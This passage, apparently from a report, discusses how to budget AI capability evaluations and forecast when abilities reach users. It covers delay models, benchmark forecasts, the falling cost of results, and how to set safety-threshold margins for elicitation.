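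The evaluator can avoid much of this computation by letting every run continue to $5, noting which tasks the model had already solved by $0.50, and extending only the failures to $50. Heron fails 90 of the 200 tasks at $5, so the first stage costs at most $1,000 and the second at most $4,050, which together is less than half the original cost. However, a model told it has only $0.50 may work differently from one that the evaluator stops at that point. A few separate runs at the low limit would show whether this matters.

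Testing fewer models can also save money. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to pick the most informative models to evaluate, and it recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the full evaluation budget, or 5% on two of the benchmarks. Their result applies to curves for a whole population of models, so it doesn't justify skipping tests of a particular model that might be dangerous.

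Evaluators should spend their remaining effort on models for which further testing could change a decision. Say a developer will add safeguards once a model can do 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and the largest elicitation gap anyone has found on those tasks is 35 points. A new model that scores 20% in a quick test would reach only 55% with a gap that large, so the quick test is probably enough. A model that scores 55% could reach 90%, so it needs the full procedure. This rule can miss a dangerous model if its gap is larger than any found before, so evaluators should also run the full procedure on an occasional low scorer picked at random.

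## How to forecast when ability will reach users

In the invented accounting test, Heron repaired at least 68% of the faults with $50 of computation per task, while employees using the default product managed 31%. To predict when its employees will reach 68%, the firm needs to forecast separately how fast the capability stock will grow and how long a given level of ability will take to reach ordinary use, because either can change without the other.

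### A simple model of the delay

Let $S(t)$ be the capability stock of the best available model at time $t$, for a fixed mix of tasks and a fixed elicitation budget. Let $L(t)$ be the delay, meaning how long ago the stock stood at the level users see today. Then

$$R(t)=S\big(t-L(t)\big),$$

and differentiating gives the rate at which users see improvement:

$$R'(t)=S'\big(t-L(t)\big)\times\big(1-L'(t)\big).$$

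If the delay is constant, $L'$ is zero and users see the full growth of the stock, but late. If the delay lengthens by six months over a year, $L'$ is 0.5 and they see half of that growth. If it lengthens by a year every year, they see no improvement, however fast the stock grows. If it lengthens faster than that, the performance they see falls. This probably happened on hard questions for the free ChatGPT users whom OpenAI stopped routing to reasoning models in December 2025.

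Suppose the stock grows by 10 points every year. The delay lengthens from 6 to 12 months in the first year, then shrinks to zero in the second year and stays there.

| | Stock | Delay | Realised performance | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 6 months | 35% | |
| After 1 year | 50% | 12 months | 40% | 5 points |
| After 2 years | 60% | None | 60% | 20 points |
| After 3 years | 70% | None | 70% | 10 points |

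A forecaster who extends the first year's trend would predict 45% for the end of the second year, which is 15 points too low. Another who extends the second year's trend would predict 80% for the end of the third, which is 10 points too high because the delay has already reached zero and can't shrink further. The first would probably write that AI was stalling and the second that it was taking off, although the stock grew at the same pace throughout.

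The model can fit almost any history of realised performance if we choose the delay $L(t)$ afterwards, so it predicts nothing until someone forecasts the delay from other evidence, such as approval times, product plans or prices. The delay also differs between groups, so an average may not describe any of them. For example, a programmer may get a new ability within weeks and a bank's staff a year later.

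Some ability never reaches users, because products refuse the request, the law forbids the use, or checking the work takes more effort than doing it. One could write $R(t)=a\,S(t-L(t))$, where $a$ is the share that eventually reaches users. If $a$ is 0.7, a stock of 60% gives users 42% even with no delay, and a forecaster who expects the gap to close will forecast 18 points too many. This permanent loss can look like a lengthening delay. If the stock grows 10 points a year, the loss would look like a delay of 1.2 years when the stock is at 40% and 1.8 years when it is at 60%.

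Self-driving taxis show how a forecaster can handle the delay separately from ability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland compares ability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Mayland assumed the share would roughly double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland suspects the experts were thinking mainly about progress in AI and paid less attention to factories and to getting permission city by city.

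### Forecasts for low and high elicitation

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives two forecasts for the same benchmarks, one for agents in a simple scaffold and one for agents in the best scaffolds publicly available at the time.

Their method has two steps. They fitted a straight line to the release dates of leading models and their Elo ratings, which come from a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from Elo rating to benchmark score:

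$$\text{Elo}=c\,t+d,\qquad \text{score}=\sigma(e\times\text{Elo}+f).$$

Here $t$ is the release date, and $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$ are estimated from the data. Far more models have an Elo rating than have taken any one agent test, so the first step can use more data. In trials on 38 older models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for leading models, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. Some of those trials looked only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence about a forecast for the following year.

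The low forecast used results from 17 models run in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. The high forecast added the best results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Benchmark | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | Reaches 90%, low | Reaches 90%, high |
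|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The gap between the two dates for 90% is the forecast delay between the best set-up and a simple one, which is 22 months for software and six months for hacking. The real delay for hacking may be longer, since Pimpale and colleagues think the two forecasts were close mainly because few people had tried hard to elicit hacking ability.

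The low forecast for software was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 77% in the February 2026 SWE-bench run described by Willison, which also used a simple scaffold. The high forecast was a little too high, as Anthropic had reported about 81% for the same model in its own set-up. The gap was therefore about four points instead of the expected 33, though looser limits on the length of runs may partly explain the difference. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% in a simple scaffold, 16 months before the low forecast's date for 90%, though memorised answers may have raised its score.

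The most likely explanation is that developers had trained their models to work as agents, so a model no longer needed a specialised scaffold to do well. The low forecast couldn't account for this because it was based on the assumption that the old relationship between Elo rating and score in a simple scaffold would hold. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that nearly all their data came from models that improved through larger-scale pre-training, and that reasoning models might make even the high forecast too low. Both forecasts predicted benchmark scores rather than realised performance, but the comparison shows how quickly a delay of nearly two years can disappear.

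### Forecasts that AI mathematics overtook

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The institute reports a median of about 20% by 2030 for both groups. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, recognises the solution, so the panel's figure also depended on how long recognition would take. Recognition requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. It took seven years for the only prize problem solved before 2026. Mayland gave 40% for 2030 but only 2% for 2027, almost entirely because of the two-year rule. His 2% will probably count as a good forecast even though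 the proof arrived a year before the deadline. It was a forecast about the delay, so we can infer very little from it about what he thought AI could do.

The 18 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave a median of August 2035, but the question similarly requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's guidance would probably disqualify the Riemann proof.

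The errors in forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis itself are harder to excuse. According to Mowshowitz, Metaculus predicted a proof in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and its forecast had moved up only to 2035 just before the announcement. Mollick reports that one top mathematician didn't expect a proof until at least 2050, even after the autumn's other breakthroughs.

Whether these forecasters misjudged existing ability or its growth depends on when they made their forecasts. According to djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the headline news in mid-2025 was that AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The Riemann proof came about 16 months later. The models of 2025 probably could not have come close to finding it on any realistic budget, though nobody seems to have tested them with the ideas available by late 2026.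 So people who forecast in 2025 mostly misjudged growth. That probably includes the mathematician Daniel Litt. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* describes his bet, which grew out of a discussion in March 2025, about whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Litt had conceded by August 2026.

Growth in AI capability can't explain the error in the last forecasts, because the proof already existed when they were made. Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November, four days before the announcement, and during those days Metaculus still showed a date around 2035. Forecasters had misjudged what AI could already do. Their error was partly excusable because Alpöge used an unreleased model, as *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) points out. But they had a public warning on 6 October, when OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known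 open problem, including one about a relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Many forecasters may simply not have updated their numbers.

The July forecasts are harder to classify, since the proof came from a newer model that also had new mathematics to build on.

Mowshowitz also describes an answer in which Claude estimated a 0.05% chance of a proof within 40 days. He thinks the biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence, since someone who asks about such a short period may know that a proof already exists.

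After the proof, some forecasts moved sharply in the opposite direction. On a real-money market, the implied chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another of the prize problems, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the rise an overreaction. People who have just seen a hidden ability appear all at once may treat that sudden gain as the new rate of growth, like the forecaster who extends the 20-point year.

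### Falling cost as an early sign

An ability often appears first at a price that few people would pay, so the price can show how far it is from ordinary use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $169 today would cost $13 in a year and $1 in two. More generally, if a result costs $c$ now, users will pay $b$, and the cost falls by a factor of $f$ each year, the wait in years is

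$$\frac{\ln(c/b)}{\ln f}.$$

The answer depends heavily on $f$, and published estimates differ by far more than their margins of error. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also measured the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but over a shorter period, from April 2024 to November 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how list prices per token changed across the whole market for models of equal ability.

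| What falls in price | Source | Annual fall | Time from $169 to $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a score | Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 2 years |
| Reaching a score with the best-value models | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 2.2 to 3.2 years |
| A token from a model of equal ability | Zhu | 1.7-fold | 10 years |
| A token from the same model | Zhu | 1.07-fold | more than 70 years |

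The last two rows assume that a result always takes the same number of tokens. They show how much of the fall comes from newer models rather than cheaper computation. A firm that kept using the same model at its list price would have saved only about 7% a year. To get from $169 to $13, it would almost certainly have to switch models, test the new one and perhaps rebuild its scaffold, all of which would add to the delay.

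Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes differently. They looked at the prices of models whose parameters are public, since competition should keep those prices close to the cost of running the models, and then removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They attribute the remaining threefold annual fall in price to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. The rest of the fall came from hardware and competition.

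The cost also falls unevenly. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows evenly between those points, the $169 result would cost about $4.50 after a year and 50 cents after two. Zhu finds that half of the total change in the index from January 2025 to July 2026 came in two months, when new models entered the market, and that the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. A few flat months are therefore weak evidence that an ability will stay expensive.

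Meanwhile, the newest abilities start out at higher and higher prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running leading models rises 3- to 18-fold a year. At the low end of that range, if the price of any given result falls tenfold a year, each year's new ability takes about half a year longer than the previous year's to reach a fixed price ($\ln 3/\ln 10\approx0.48$). People with a fixed budget then get one year's worth of new ability every 1.48 years, so they see only about two-thirds of the stock's growth. This could make progress look slower to ordinary users even as prices fall.

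Computing is only part of the cost of a finished task. If an employee who costs $60 an hour spends 20 minutes checking the $169 result, the total is $189. That total falls to $33 after one year and $21 after two, so a 169-fold fall in the cost of computation cuts the cost of the work only ninefold. After that, cheaper computation hardly helps, and it is more useful for a forecaster to track how much checking the model's work requires. Zhu's data don't establish that the price of a completed task has fallen at constant quality, although the token counts behind that result came from a single measurement in mid-2026.

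Price is also a poor measure of whether people have access to hardware or permission to use it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several measures. A determined person with a good home computer should therefore be able to get an ability in those areas within roughly a year of its appearance in the leading models. Most people will never install such a model, so this lag is much more useful to safety evaluators than to economists.

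### Choosing the measure for the decision

For a safety threshold, the relevant quantity is the capability stock at the budget of a determined attacker, plus a margin for elicitation that the evaluators missed or that people will develop later. If the threshold is $\theta$, the developer should act when

$$\hat S(b)+M\ge\theta,$$

where $\hat S(b)$ is the evaluators' best score and $M$ is the margin.

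Past elicitation gaps offer a rough guide to the size of $M$. METR's work on GPT-4 added 8 points after OpenAI's own post-training. Better scaffolds added about 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified and up to 28 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Starace's experiment. Evaluators who have already tried several scaffolds and fine-tuned the model can justify a margin closer to 8 points than to 29. They shouldn't assume the margin can shrink with each generation, because the gap in Starace's results did not reliably shrink as models became more capable.

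The margin also has to cover the gains models make before safeguards are in place. If the developer's models gain 10 points a year, the next test is six months away, and safeguards take another three months to build, the margin needs an extra 7.5 points. With an elicitation margin of 28 points and a threshold of 80%, the developer should act once a model scores about 45%. If anyone can download the model, the margin should cover years of other people's work, because the developer can't take the model back.

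A margin this large will cause false alarms. Let $p$ be the probability that the model really is above the threshold, $C_m$ the cost of missing that, and $C_f$ the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Acting is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}.$$

If a miss would be 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act at a probability of about 5%. But false alarms also do harm, so $C_f$ isn't zero. Limits on hacking help also hinder people who defend networks, and the staff who have to enforce a threshold may stop supporting it if nearly every new model crosses it.

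Economic forecasts need realised performance and the delay instead. Adding a safety margin to them makes them wrong. In the earlier example, the stock is 50% after one year and users get 40%, but a labour ministry that added 35 points to the stock would plan for 85%.

| Decision | What to forecast | Cost of an estimate that is too low | Cost of an estimate that is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to add safeguards | Stock at an attacker's budget, plus a margin | A dangerous model goes out unprotected | Useful work is delayed or blocked |
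| Whether a firm should adopt AI now | Stock at the firm's budget, and the cost of setup and checking | The firm pays for work a model could do | The firm buys tools or cuts staff too early |
| Jobs, wages and productivity | Realised performance and the delay | Training and support arrive late | Money goes to disruption that hasn't come |

For jobs and productivity, neither error is always worse, so the forecaster should give a range. Most of its width may come from uncertainty about the delay. At the end of the first year in the example, even a forecaster who knows that the stock will grow by another 10 points can't give one number for the second year, because users will get 45% if the delay lengthens by another six months, 50% if it stays at a year, and 60% if it disappears. A ministry could prepare for 50% and check every few months whether prices, default models or approval times have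 changed, because those are likely to change before the employment figures do.
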